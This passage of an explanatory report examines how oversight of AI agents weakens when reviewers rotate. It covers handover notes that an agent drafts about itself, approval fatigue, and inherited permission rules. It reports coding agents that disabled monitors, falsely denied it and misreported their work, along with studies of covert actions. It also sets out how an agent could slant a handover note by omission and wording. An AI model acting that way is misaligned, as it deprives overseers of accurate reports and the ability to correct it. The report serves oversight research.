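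Training could have produced overzealous agents if it rewarded finishing the job over respecting its limits. A tendency to evade monitoring would be more worrying, though it would not prove a long-term goal, since an agent might avoid monitors because they interrupt its work. The false denial looks worse than zeal, but Guo and colleagues' agents also misreported their work when there was no monitor to evade. OpenAI has found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, but forgetfulness cannot be the whole explanation because these two agents had explicitly considered the monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the company plans to separate the explanations by comparing matched test cases, rerunning agents from the same decision point and examining the models' internal activity. A matched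 pair might give the same instruction in both cases but apply it to a monitor in one and an unrelated safeguard in the other. The agent would treat the two differently only if it had a specific tendency to evade monitoring.

Whatever the cause, a weakened monitor stays weak until somebody notices, so a later overseer who never met the agent could receive fewer warnings. The October cases also go beyond those in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The catalogue lists 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 combined overreach with deception, but in none did an agent effectively disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs. METR selected conspicuous cases, many from companies' own reports, so the catalogue does not show how common such behaviour is.

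The most direct hints of strategic behaviour come from simulations. The AI developer Anthropic has published experimental scenarios in which agents mislabelled transcripts to shape what happened downstream. It describes these as early warning signs and stresses that they were not real-world incidents. OpenAI and the research firm Apollo Research tested whether training could reduce covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to a task. Tangermann's *OpenAI Tries to Train AI Not to Deceive Users* reports that such actions became about 30 times rarer, but some serious failures remained. The models also often recognised that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

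No agent is known to have influenced one human overseer in order to benefit under the next, so strategic influence of this kind remains hypothetical. For selection, there is evidence for several of the steps but not for the complete loop. An organisation that looked only for scheming could miss the more likely possibility that H trusts the agent because its summaries are pleasant to read and usually correct.

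## Handover notes: how a document shapes the successor's judgment

Over the year, D handled 400 storage requests from the agent and refused 12. A log records each request, the agent's reasons, D's questions and the decision. Reading it all would take H 20 hours at three minutes a request, so the agent condenses it into a one-page handover note. D corrects and signs the note, and H reads it before judging any requests.

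To write the page, the agent has to choose which events to include, condense them, decide how to word them and suggest what H should do. At each step, it can shift H's judgment without writing anything false.

Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where staff hand over patients every day and researchers can compare a note with the record behind it. This evidence applies imperfectly to AI oversight. Clinicians usually examine the patient soon after reading the note, which gives them a chance to correct errors. This agent also drafts the notes about itself, which patients don't do.

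### Choosing which events to report

Nine times, D refused a request for administrator rights because it had no end time, then approved it when the agent added one. When the agent drafts the note, it treats these nine refusals as settled and describes only the three that might come up again. It gives the correct total of 400 requests and doesn't claim that its list of refusals is complete.

| Type of storage request | Requests | Refusals in the log | Refusals on the page |
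|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights | 80 | 9 (11.3%) | 0 (0%) |
| Everything else | 320 | 3 (0.9%) | 3 (0.9%) |
| Total | 400 | 12 (3%) | 3 (0.75%) |

H infers that D refused one request in 133, when D refused one in 33. The error is worse for requests for administrator rights, because all the missing refusals were of that kind. If H knows that 80 of the requests were for administrator rights, H will conclude that D never refused one. Even a statistically careful reader would be misled, because zero refusals in 80 requests is good evidence, at the usual 95% level, that the underlying rate is below about 3.7%, when the true rate is 11.3%.

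The inferred rate also changes how H interprets a warning sign. Suppose D's refusals were all correct, and 80% of the requests that deserve refusal are unusually broad, compared with 5% of the rest. Based on the log, 29 of the 400 requests would be unusually broad and about 10 of those would deserve refusal, so a broad request has a one in three chance of deserving refusal. Based on the page, the chance is about one in nine. H could therefore reasonably approve the same request that D refused.

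A little checking would expose this mistake. If H judged the next 20 requests for administrator rights from scratch, and the old rate still held, there would be a 91% chance that at least one deserved refusal. But the handover notes give H no reason to check.

Omission is also the most common error in AI-written medical notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits of AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of the errors the auditors found. A concise note has to leave things out, so these figures depend partly on what each auditor thought belonged in it.

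### Fitting the record onto one page

Shortening a text loses facts even when the writer has no bias about which ones to drop. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models summarise doctors' notes from 100 emergency visits. GPT-4 cut a typical note from about 800 words to 235. Emergency doctors compared each summary with its source and found an inaccuracy in 10% of GPT-4's summaries but a relevant omission in 47%. One summary left out a concern that the patient had overdosed on Tylenol.

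The older model, GPT-3.5, had made inaccurate statements in 36% of its summaries and left out something relevant in 50%. Moving to GPT-4 removed most of the inaccuracies but hardly any of the omissions. GPT-4 also invented something in 42% of its summaries, but this was most often a guess at words redacted to protect the patient's privacy, which would not happen in ordinary use. Both models are old, and a current one would probably do better on all three measures.

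A summary can mislead even if it mentions every refusal. Suppose all nine refusals of administrator rights came in the first half of the year, when D still questioned each request. The agent could truthfully write that D had refused none since June. H would probably conclude that the agent's requests had improved, when D may only have stopped questioning them.

The agent might also keep a conclusion but omit the events behind it. For example, it might note that requests for administrator rights "now carry an end time" without mentioning the refusals that led to this. Fox and colleagues found such omissions especially hard to detect. In one test note, they deleted a finding from the examination section, but the doctor's overall assessment still referred to it. The note read normally, and none of their automated checks flagged it.

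Summaries can also favour the start of their source. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, tested how AI models summarise product reviews and news interviews. In 10.12% of cases, the summary resembled the first third of the source noticeably more than the middle third. A peer reviewer of the paper pointed out that the cut-off for "noticeably" was somewhat arbitrary. Still, a log entry for an approval request naturally opens with the agent's reasons and ends with the human reviewer's questions, so a summariser with this tendency would favour the agent's side.

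### Putting it into words

Two accurate accounts of the same event can leave different impressions. The right-hand column shows what the agent could write instead of a blunter entry.

| What happened | A milder description, also true |
|---|---|
| D refused a request for administrator rights with no end time | D approved the request once it had an end time |
| The agent kept its rights for six hours after a 20-minute job | Access remained available throughout the maintenance period |
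| D could not see why the job needed permission to delete files | D asked for clarification of the permissions |

A randomised experiment has shown that the wording of a patient's notes can affect readers' decisions. Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues recruited 413 medical students and junior doctors at one American medical centre and randomly gave each one of two notes about the same hypothetical patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease who had come to the emergency department in severe pain. Both notes contained the same medical information, but one used neutral language and the other used phrases from real patient records that cast doubt on the man's pain or put him in a bad light. For example, he is "not tolerating" his oxygen mask in the neutral note and "refuses" it in the other.

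Readers of the stigmatising note had worse attitudes towards the patient, averaging 20.3 on a scale from 7 to 35, against 25.1 for readers of the neutral one. The junior doctors also chose weaker treatment for his pain after the stigmatising note, averaging 4.7 on a scale from 2 to 7, against 5.3 after the neutral one.

Many of these readers could tell that the note was slanted. Only 45% of those who read the stigmatising version thought its writer had a neutral or positive attitude to the patient, compared with 88% for the neutral version. When Goddu and colleagues asked what revealed the writer's attitude, many picked out the loaded phrases. Noticing the slant evidently did not cancel its effect. H might likewise sense that the agent's page is a little too positive and still be reassured by it.

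The experiment probably overstates the effect of a typical note. The two versions differed in about 20 places, far more than most real notes would, and some of the differences went beyond wording to add details, such as the patient spending time with friends outside a McDonald's. The readers also had no patient to examine. H will have real requests to look at, although the agent writes those too.

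Uncertainty is easy to lose at this stage. Fox and colleagues compared clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations and found cases in which a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. Designers can instruct an AI drafter to avoid this. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), which examines how AI-written notes affect other AI systems that read them later, tells the drafter to keep every hedge and every negative finding, and to write nothing that the source does not support. This is a sensible rule for wording, but the page with nine missing refusals would still satisfy it.

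AI summarisers also change the tone of a text without being asked. In Alessa and colleagues' tests, a separate model labelled each source and its summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the two labels differed in 26.42% of cases. The researchers then gave 70 people either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Of those who read summaries, 84% said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the originals.

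The researchers deliberately chose examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, so the gap of 32 percentage points is not the effect of a typical summary. In the paper's first version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), four models turned a negative product review into a positive summary only 1.4–2.2% of the time, and the most common change was from positive to neutral. The labels are also crude, because each review gets a single word even if it mixes praise and complaints.

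The two results suggest that AI summaries often shift the tone a little and that a large shift can change what people decide. Neither shows how much the common, small shifts matter. The models were mostly small, and newer models may be more faithful, but the study gives no sign of this. The two more recent models that Alessa and colleagues added in response to peer reviewers changed the label in 42–46% of news interviews, compared with 22–26% for the original four.

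### Suggesting what to approve

If the agent writes a recommendation such as "approve storage clean-ups unless something looks unusual", H may find the advice good or bad, but can't check it against the logs the way H could check a count. The recommendation could also affect more decisions than any other line on the page, since it applies to every clean-up request H will see.

The best large study of a similar effect involved a much weaker hint. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) analysed 108,019 emergency visits to US veterans' hospitals between 2011 and 2018 by patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, which doctors have to test for separately. Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse entered a brief reason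 for the visit. Most entries gave only the symptom, but 4.1% also named heart failure.

| Adjusted results | Entry named heart failure | Entry did not |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to the test, if done | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Clot diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

When the nurse's entry named heart failure, doctors tested for a clot about a third less often. All of those entries were true. Ly and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, meaning that the doctors adjusted too little from what the nurse had written.

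The main objection is that the patients for whom nurses named heart failure differed from the others. They tended to have had the condition longer and more severely, and they had fewer of the recorded risk factors for a clot, so doctors might have been right to test them less. Ly and colleagues adjusted for these differences, compared visits handled by the same doctor, and repeated the analysis on a smaller set of closely matched visits, all with similar results. Their best reply is in the last row of the table, where patients whose entries mentioned heart failure turned out to have clots about as often as the others. They should have had fewer if the entry had picked out patients at lower risk.

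That reply is good but not conclusive. Clots were so rare that a modest difference in risk could have gone unnoticed. The evidence for late diagnosis is even weaker, because only about 4,400 entries named heart failure. The unadjusted rates imply that doctors found a clot during roughly two of those visits, when they might have expected ten or eleven. Some patients may also have told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart failure was acting up, so the doctor may have been responding to the patient rather than the entry. The drop in testing is well established, and the entry probably caused part of it. It is unknown whether any patient was harmed, and Ly and colleagues think that anchoring accounts for only a small part of delayed diagnosis overall.

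For H, anchoring would add to the error caused by the missing refusals. Suppose H carefully judges 40 requests for administrator rights and finds four that deserve refusal. If H believes the page, which shows 80 requests and no refusals, the combined rate is four in 120, or 3.3%. That figure is far too low, but H has reasoned correctly from bad information. A reader who also anchored on the page would reach an even lower estimate, perhaps by dismissing the four as bad luck. Correcting the page would fix the missing refusals but not the anchoring.

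Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the patient's general signs and symptoms instead of a specific diagnosis. In D's note, the equivalent would be writing "80 requests for administrator rights, 9 refused" and omitting "routine clean-up". But omitting a label often discards real knowledge. A clot is not the cause of breathlessness in most patients with heart failure, and a doctor who ignored this would order many needless scans.

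### Signing and reading in a hurry

The company's safeguard against a slanted draft is D's signature. A pilot at the University of California, Davis, gives some idea of how thoroughly busy professionals correct AI-written drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 doctors used an AI scribe for two months in 2024. In the 960 notes with usable data, the typical doctor's edits changed 9% of the words, and doctors left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% of words changed to 69.3%.

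Light editing is not necessarily careless. The doctors also rated 356 drafts and found nothing wrong with about two thirds. But 18% left out something the doctor would have included, which made omission the most common fault. To catch an omission, the doctor has to remember what happened, typically over about four hours in this case. D, in the last week of the job, has to remember refusals from the past year that ended in approval.

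H then reads the page with a queue of requests waiting. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on junior doctors preparing for a handover. The longer information took to verify, the more likely the doctors were to rely on memory for it, and they made more errors as a result. H has no memory of these events, so the quick alternative to checking the log is to believe the page.

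A good summary may discourage people from checking. In *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews*, Wang, Tong and Dong (2025) describe a field experiment in which the travel site Trip.com showed some users an AI summary of hotel reviews. Those users bought more often, and they put less effort into reading detailed reviews and more into looking at other hotels. That may be a good use of time when choosing a hotel, but an overseer who relies on a summary in the same way clears the queue faster and sees less of the evidence.

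Knowing where to look would partly relieve H's time pressure. Reading all 400 log entries would take H 20 hours, but reading the 12 refusals would take 36 minutes. If the page gave the number of refusals, H would know that reading them could easily fit into the first week.

### AI-written notes in hospitals since 2024

The medical version of D's note is the handoff note, which an emergency doctor writes for the ward that takes over the patient. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early study of AI drafting, tested a small version of Meta's Llama 2 model trained on records from a New York hospital. Three emergency doctors rated the model's notes and physicians' notes for 50 patients on five-point scales. The AI notes received 4.04 for usefulness and 4.06 for safety, against 4.36 and 4.50 for the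 physicians' notes.

Invented facts were few and posed little or no danger. The raters worried more about missing information and faulty reasoning. On a scale where 1 meant a threat to life, they gave the AI notes a safety score of 2 in 8.7% of ratings because of missing information and in 7.3% because of faulty reasoning. They never scored the physicians' notes that low for either problem. The AI notes nevertheless scored higher than the physicians' notes on standard automated measures. Two of the three measures are based on how closely a note resembles edited reference notes, and Hartman and colleagues had trained the model to imitate notes of that kind.

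Later systems have closed most of this gap. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study at a Dutch university hospital in April 2025, had eight clinicians compare 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which were which. They rated the AI versions as equally correct, more concise and less complete, and the total scores did not differ. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%.

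Commercial AI scribes still make consequential mistakes. Fox and colleagues ran three of them on the same 142 consultations and confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of the resulting notes. The largest group of failures involved missing or incorrect information about allergies and medication. Two of the three scribes also described a physical examination in notes of telephone calls.

Companies that cannot afford to have people check every note often use a second AI model as a judge. Fox and colleagues tested this approach with 500 pairs of notes, each with one good version and one containing a single known error. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the good one, where guessing would give 50%. Eight judge designs did so in 79–94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission. Fox and colleagues suggest that omissions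 are harder to detect because they leave no text for the model to examine.

Rewording the instructions did not help, but it did help to have the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods still missed most of the notes with omissions, flagging 36.9% of them, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the good notes. Doctors may be less prone to this weakness, since Fox and colleagues cite another study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors.

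An overseer's note should be easier to check than a doctor's, at least for the omissions in this example. The software records every refusal, so anyone can compare the 12 in the log with the three in the note. That comparison would not reveal a question D asked before approving, or a doubt D never typed.

### The case for keeping the note

H would probably be worse off with no note. Williams and colleagues cite research in which patients whose hospital visit had no written summary were 79% more likely to be readmitted within a week. Departments that skip summaries may be worse in other ways too, so the missing summary may not explain the whole difference. Bishop and colleagues mention workplaces where people without a standard handover sheet solved the same problems again every shift, and note that hospitals that introduced structured handover schemes had fewer medical errors.

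For an overseer, the most valuable part of the note is probably what D knows that isn't in the log. Bishop and colleagues studied 13 handovers of a computer-based task in which people stopped partway and wrote a report for a successor. They compared the person's report, the system's records, and an AI-written combination of the two. They estimated that the combination would save a successor more effort than either source alone. The people's reports also contained a good deal of advice on strategy that the system's records could not supply. Bishop and colleagues did not test whether successors performed better with the combined report, and 13 cases is a small sample.

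In the same study, a model that was only given both sources and asked to summarise them passed on considerably more misinformation than a system that first matched the facts, marked conflicts and recorded where each fact came from. H could use such markings, because a statement that rests only on the agent's own account deserves more doubt than one that D has confirmed.

Comparing the agent's page with a perfect note would also be unfair, because D would not write one. Fox and colleagues had AI models check 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections against transcripts. Every note differed from its transcript in some way that mattered, with averages of 10.7 differences per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The phrases in Goddu and colleagues' stigmatising note came from records written by real clinicians. By the fourth quarter, D was approving requests for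 administrator rights in under a minute, and might well have left out the same nine refusals when writing alone.

The stronger reason to worry about an AI drafter is that it writes every note. Suppose a team keeps its last four handover notes, and each writer has a 75% chance of leaving out the pattern in the refusals. If four people wrote the notes independently, there would be a 68% chance that at least one mentioned it. If one agent drafted all four by the same rule, the chance could be as low as 25%. But human writers have this advantage only if they make different mistakes, and reviewers who have worked side by side may have learned to overlook the same things.

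## How a team's idea of a routine approval shifts

H learns from E, F and G what counts as a routine approval, but that standard may have shifted a long way before H arrived, without anyone deciding to change it.

For example, the reviewers at first question every request the agent makes for administrator rights over storage. After dozens turn out to be harmless, asking begins to feel like wasted effort, and approval fatigue sets in. One busy afternoon somebody approves 60 minutes of access without asking about the length. Nothing goes wrong, so that approval becomes a precedent. The next request, for 63 minutes, looks ordinary beside 60, and the one after that only has to look ordinary beside 63. Eventually a reviewer tires of approving requests that the team never refuses and grants a standing permission, after which nobody sees the requests.

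Sociologists call the general process normalisation of deviance, a term from research on how NASA came to accept damage to space-shuttle parts that had not yet caused a disaster.

### Fifteen small steps

If each request asks for 5% more than the last one approved, the length of access after n steps is

60 × 1.05ⁿ minutes

After 14 steps, the approved access lasts 119 minutes, and after 15 it lasts 125. If risk rises in proportion to the length of access, the team now accepts about twice the original risk, although no single approval added more than six minutes.

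| Increase per step | Steps until the risk has doubled | Risk after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 1.6 times the original |
| 5% | 15 | 11 times |
| 10% | 8 | 117 times |

The growth happens because reviewers compare each request with the last approval instead of the original one. If they refuse only requests more than 20% above their point of comparison, they will never refuse a 5% increase over the last approval. If they compared each request with the original 60 minutes, their limit would be 72 minutes, and they would refuse the fourth 5% increase, a request for 73 minutes.

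This can happen even if the agent does not push in one direction. If each request is equally likely to be 5% above or 5% below the largest one approved so far, and the largest always remains the precedent, the risk still doubles after about 30 requests instead of 15. D handled 80 requests for administrator rights in a year, enough for the risk to double twice.

The 5% figure is only an illustration. Real jobs have a natural size, and somebody will notice if a 20-minute clean-up grows into a week-long one. Compounding is most plausible for things that can grow gradually, such as time, money or the number of folders. People seem to be more alert to changes of kind, such as going from reading files to deleting them, so compounding is less plausible there.

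### How closely people read requests

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report some evidence for that alertness in *Let the Agent Do It?*, for which they interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a fast tool. Fewer than half said they read requests carefully, and the true share is probably lower, since people tend to flatter themselves on such questions.

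Reading an approval prompt carefully does not always reveal what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they cannot show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

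### Anthropic's permission data

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for approval before it runs commands or changes files. In March 2026, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. In August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

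Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many users click through commands by reflex. That is a reasonable guess, but the percentages alone don't establish it. Most commands are probably harmless, so 3% could be roughly the right share to refuse. People also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, which has little to do with danger.

An experiment tested the guess more directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran either way. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check, an AI model that reviews each proposed action in place of the user. The company published the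 totals and the number of disagreements between the testers and the check, and the remaining counts can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

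The decline fits approval fatigue well, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people at different points. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to pay attention than a reviewer responsible for a company's storage. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were blatant, whereas real overreach usually looks more like a sensible next step.

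Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures to explain why, from August 14, new sessions on several of its plans would start in "auto mode", in which the check replaces most prompts. A coding agent is more useful if it stops less often, and Anthropic advertises in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The check was also compared with hired testers clicking through dozens of prompts, who are much easier to outperform than a specialist who reviews a few risky requests a day. Still, the company seems to believe its figures, since its staff told the programmer Simon Willison that almost everyone there uses auto mode.

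Anthropic extended the default to most of its Claude apps in late October. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. GitHub made a similar screening mode generally available in its Copilot tools on October 26, Thomas reports in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement*.

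People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach. They had few decisions to make, each action was described in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved refusal. A reviewer who keeps finding problems has a reason to keep looking. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to what an overseer sees in a real queue.

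In Yan's study, another group first set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved case by case. The rules themselves accounted for little of this difference. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most of the overreach still came to them as a prompt, and they approved two thirds of it. The group without rules approved 40%. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test that. The comparison of approval rates is also exploratory, because people with rules were prompted only about the kinds of action they had marked "ask".

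### From a click to a settings file

Software can preserve a habit after people stop practising it. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created at least one standing rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules were very broad: 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programming languages such as Python to run anything, which the company considers essentially equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

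The growth is weaker evidence of changing judgment than it looks. A rule stays in force until somebody deletes it, so the share of users who have ever made one tends to rise over time even if everyone is as careful as before. Rules are also a problem for rotation because they can stay in force after the person who made them has left the role.

A user can create a standing approval rule with one click. Anthropic's permissions documentation shows a prompt in which Claude asks to run a project's tests. The user can approve the command once, or let Claude run it with any text added after it, without being asked again. The second choice applies to every later session in the same repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. One approval therefore covers many commands, possibly more than the user realizes. In one of the documentation's examples, a rule allows anything starting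 with "devbox run", which launches other commands, so the rule would also allow a command that deletes the whole working folder.

Whether a successor inherits the rule depends on which file it sits in, as Anthropic's guide to settings explains.

| Where the rule is stored | Whom it affects | Would H inherit it from D? |
|---|---|---|
| D's personal file for the project | D | Not normally, because the file stays on D's machine |
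| The project's shared file, once somebody adds it to the repository | Everyone who copies the repository | Yes, after H marks the folder as trusted |
| Settings that the organisation deploys | Everyone it deploys them to | Yes |

In the command-line version, a click writes only to the personal file, so most standing approvals leave with the person who gave them. But approvals can reach the shared file in other ways. The guide encourages teams to share a common set of permissions through the repository, which saves newcomers from answering the same prompts. In VS Code, the approval card lets the user pick the shared file as the destination. A built-in command can also turn habitual approvals into shared rules. In Classmethod's *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve*, a developer describes how it scanned the 50 most recent sessions, looked for frequent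 requests and merged them into the project's shared file. Out of more than 600 past calls, it added only four tools, all for retrieving documents. But the frequency of a request is a poor measure of how carefully anyone considered it, and Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

When H first opens the project, Claude Code prompts H to trust the folder, and accepting activates every allow-rule in the shared file. Leaving a rule out of a personal file does not cancel it, because the software combines the lists. H can restore the approval prompt by adding an "ask" rule, which overrides "allow", but must first notice the inherited rule. A built-in screen lists every rule and the file it came from, and the repository's history should show who added each one, though perhaps not why.

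Auto mode weakens this kind of inheritance but does not end it. While it is on, the software ignores the broadest allow-rules so that the commands they cover go through the automated check. The rules stay in the file and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

Some teams now write the norm down. In November 2026, Anthropic released a test version of Claude Ship, a service that reviews proposed code changes. According to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, a team describes which changes count as routine in a policy file in its repository, and Claude can then approve those on its own. A written policy is at least easier to find and dispute than a shared feeling about what is safe.

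In *Learning in public cleaning up Claude Code settings*, the developer Nadel was almost certain that he had allowed too much, and asked Claude to look for redundant or dangerous entries in his list of permissions. This was a sensible way to start a tedious job, but if a team of overseers did the same, the agent would have a say in which of its own permissions look excessive.

### When moving the line is an improvement

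If reviewers miss 86% of dangerous commands, a team loses little protection when it gradually stops reading approval prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check alone would have caught 937 commands, compared with 943 for the check and the testers together.

The company's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions.

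The check also blocks one kind of influence that rotating overseers does not prevent. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that the agent could not use them to sway the check toward a bad decision.

Users who spend less attention on approving each action can also put more into correcting the AI as it works. An Anthropic analysis from February 2026, reprinted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* adds that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that the share rose with experience. Experienced users therefore checked less in advance and corrected more along the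 way. This works for code, which is usually easy to restore, but much less well for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a backup.

The check can also rely too much on precedent. In March, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic conceded that the switch was "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that a human review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which is H's job.

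A good check also doesn't make up for an inattentive reviewer. In a third group in Yan's study, a model screened the actions first and referred all seven cases of overreach to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

### Telling learning from drift

Suppose a team's approval rate climbs from 72% to 88%, and that ten in every hundred requests deserve refusal.

| | Approved, of 90 harmless requests | Approved, of 10 that deserve refusal | Approval rate |
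|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 70 | 2 | 72% |
| Later, if the team has learned | 86 | 2 | 88% |
| Later, if the team has drifted | 80 | 8 | 88% |

The approval rate is the same in both later cases, but the team may or may not still refuse the bad requests. Checking this requires correct answers that don't come from the team. Someone can judge a sample of old approvals again by the original standard, or the organisation can add seeded cases, which are requests with a known correct answer, as Anthropic did with its testers.

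Without such an answer, even a large study can leave the question open. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, while approval of human-written code in those projects fell over the same months. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments per review in their latest reviews than in their earliest, although the AI's submissions were not getting shorter.

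Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: trust that the agents had earned, a growing backlog, and habit. They favour habit, chiefly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose also tended to comment less. But better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers would find less to object to. Their stronger evidence is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. If the agents had improved, approval should have risen among new and experienced reviewers alike. However, experience and date rise together for any one reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the code improved.

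Outcomes can provide some of the missing evidence. Anthropic says that on the Claude Code team, the number of accepted changes more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that the team later reversed fell by more than 40%. If the team had been approving changes without checking them, that share would probably have risen. But someone has to notice a fault before the team can reverse the change, and people who have stopped looking closely notice fewer faults.

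A clean record proves little about rare accidents. If 400 approvals have caused no harm, the usual 95% calculation still allows an accident rate of up to about 0.75%, or three accidents in the next 400 approvals. That rate may be acceptable if an accident means restarting a server, but not if it means losing an archive. The record also covers only requests like those already approved, so 400 uneventful one-hour grants of access do not establish that two-hour grants are as safe.

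How reviewers spend their time is another clue. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether review time rises with the complexity of the agent's work, and whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise. A reviewer who has learned which requests are harmless should review those quickly and take longer over unfamiliar ones, while one who has drifted will be quick with both. These signs are only suggestive, and Mitchell and colleagues caution that people may change their behavior to satisfy the measure once they know about it.

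A team that has learned something should be able to say what it learned. The reviewers might explain that they no longer ask for an end time because the agent now gives one in every request. That justifies spending less time checking for one, but not accepting 125 minutes where they once accepted 60.

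## How a norm passes to people who never met its source

By the eighth quarter, nobody on the storage team has worked with the four original reviewers, so their habit of quick approval can survive only if the people who learned it from them have taught it to others. Social psychologists have studied this process in the laboratory since 1961. They establish a norm in a small group, replace the members one at a time, and measure how much of it remains after everyone who met its source has left.

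### A light that does not move

The first of these experiments used an illusion in which a small, stationary light seems to drift in a completely dark room. Because the movement isn't real, people have nothing to check their estimates against. Jacobs and Campbell (1961) had groups call out how far the light seemed to move. Some members were "plants", the experimenters' collaborators who posed as ordinary participants and always said 15 or 16 inches. People in groups without plants said about 4 inches. After each round of estimates, a newcomer replaced one member, starting with the plants. Researchers call the period between two replacements a generation.

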